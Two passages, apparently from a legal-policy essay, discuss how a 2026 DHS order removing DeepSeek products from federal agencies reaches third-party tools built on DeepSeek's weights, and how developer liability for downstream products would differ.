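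Rules about a model's use in other companies' products cause the same difficulty. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. According to KIberblick's *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (2026), the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A Californian company that built a search tool on DeepSeek's published weights could therefore lose its federal customers, and DeepSeek could not prevent this by leaving the United States.

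The DHS order to remove DeepSeek from federal agencies' systems does not create a true conflict, because it applies to the agencies and requires nothing of DeepSeek. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that the order does not cover private use and that agencies will find it hard to trace third-party products containing DeepSeek's models. If Congress instead made developers liable for every American product containing their models, DeepSeek could close its own American service and still be liable for products whose makers it had never dealt with.
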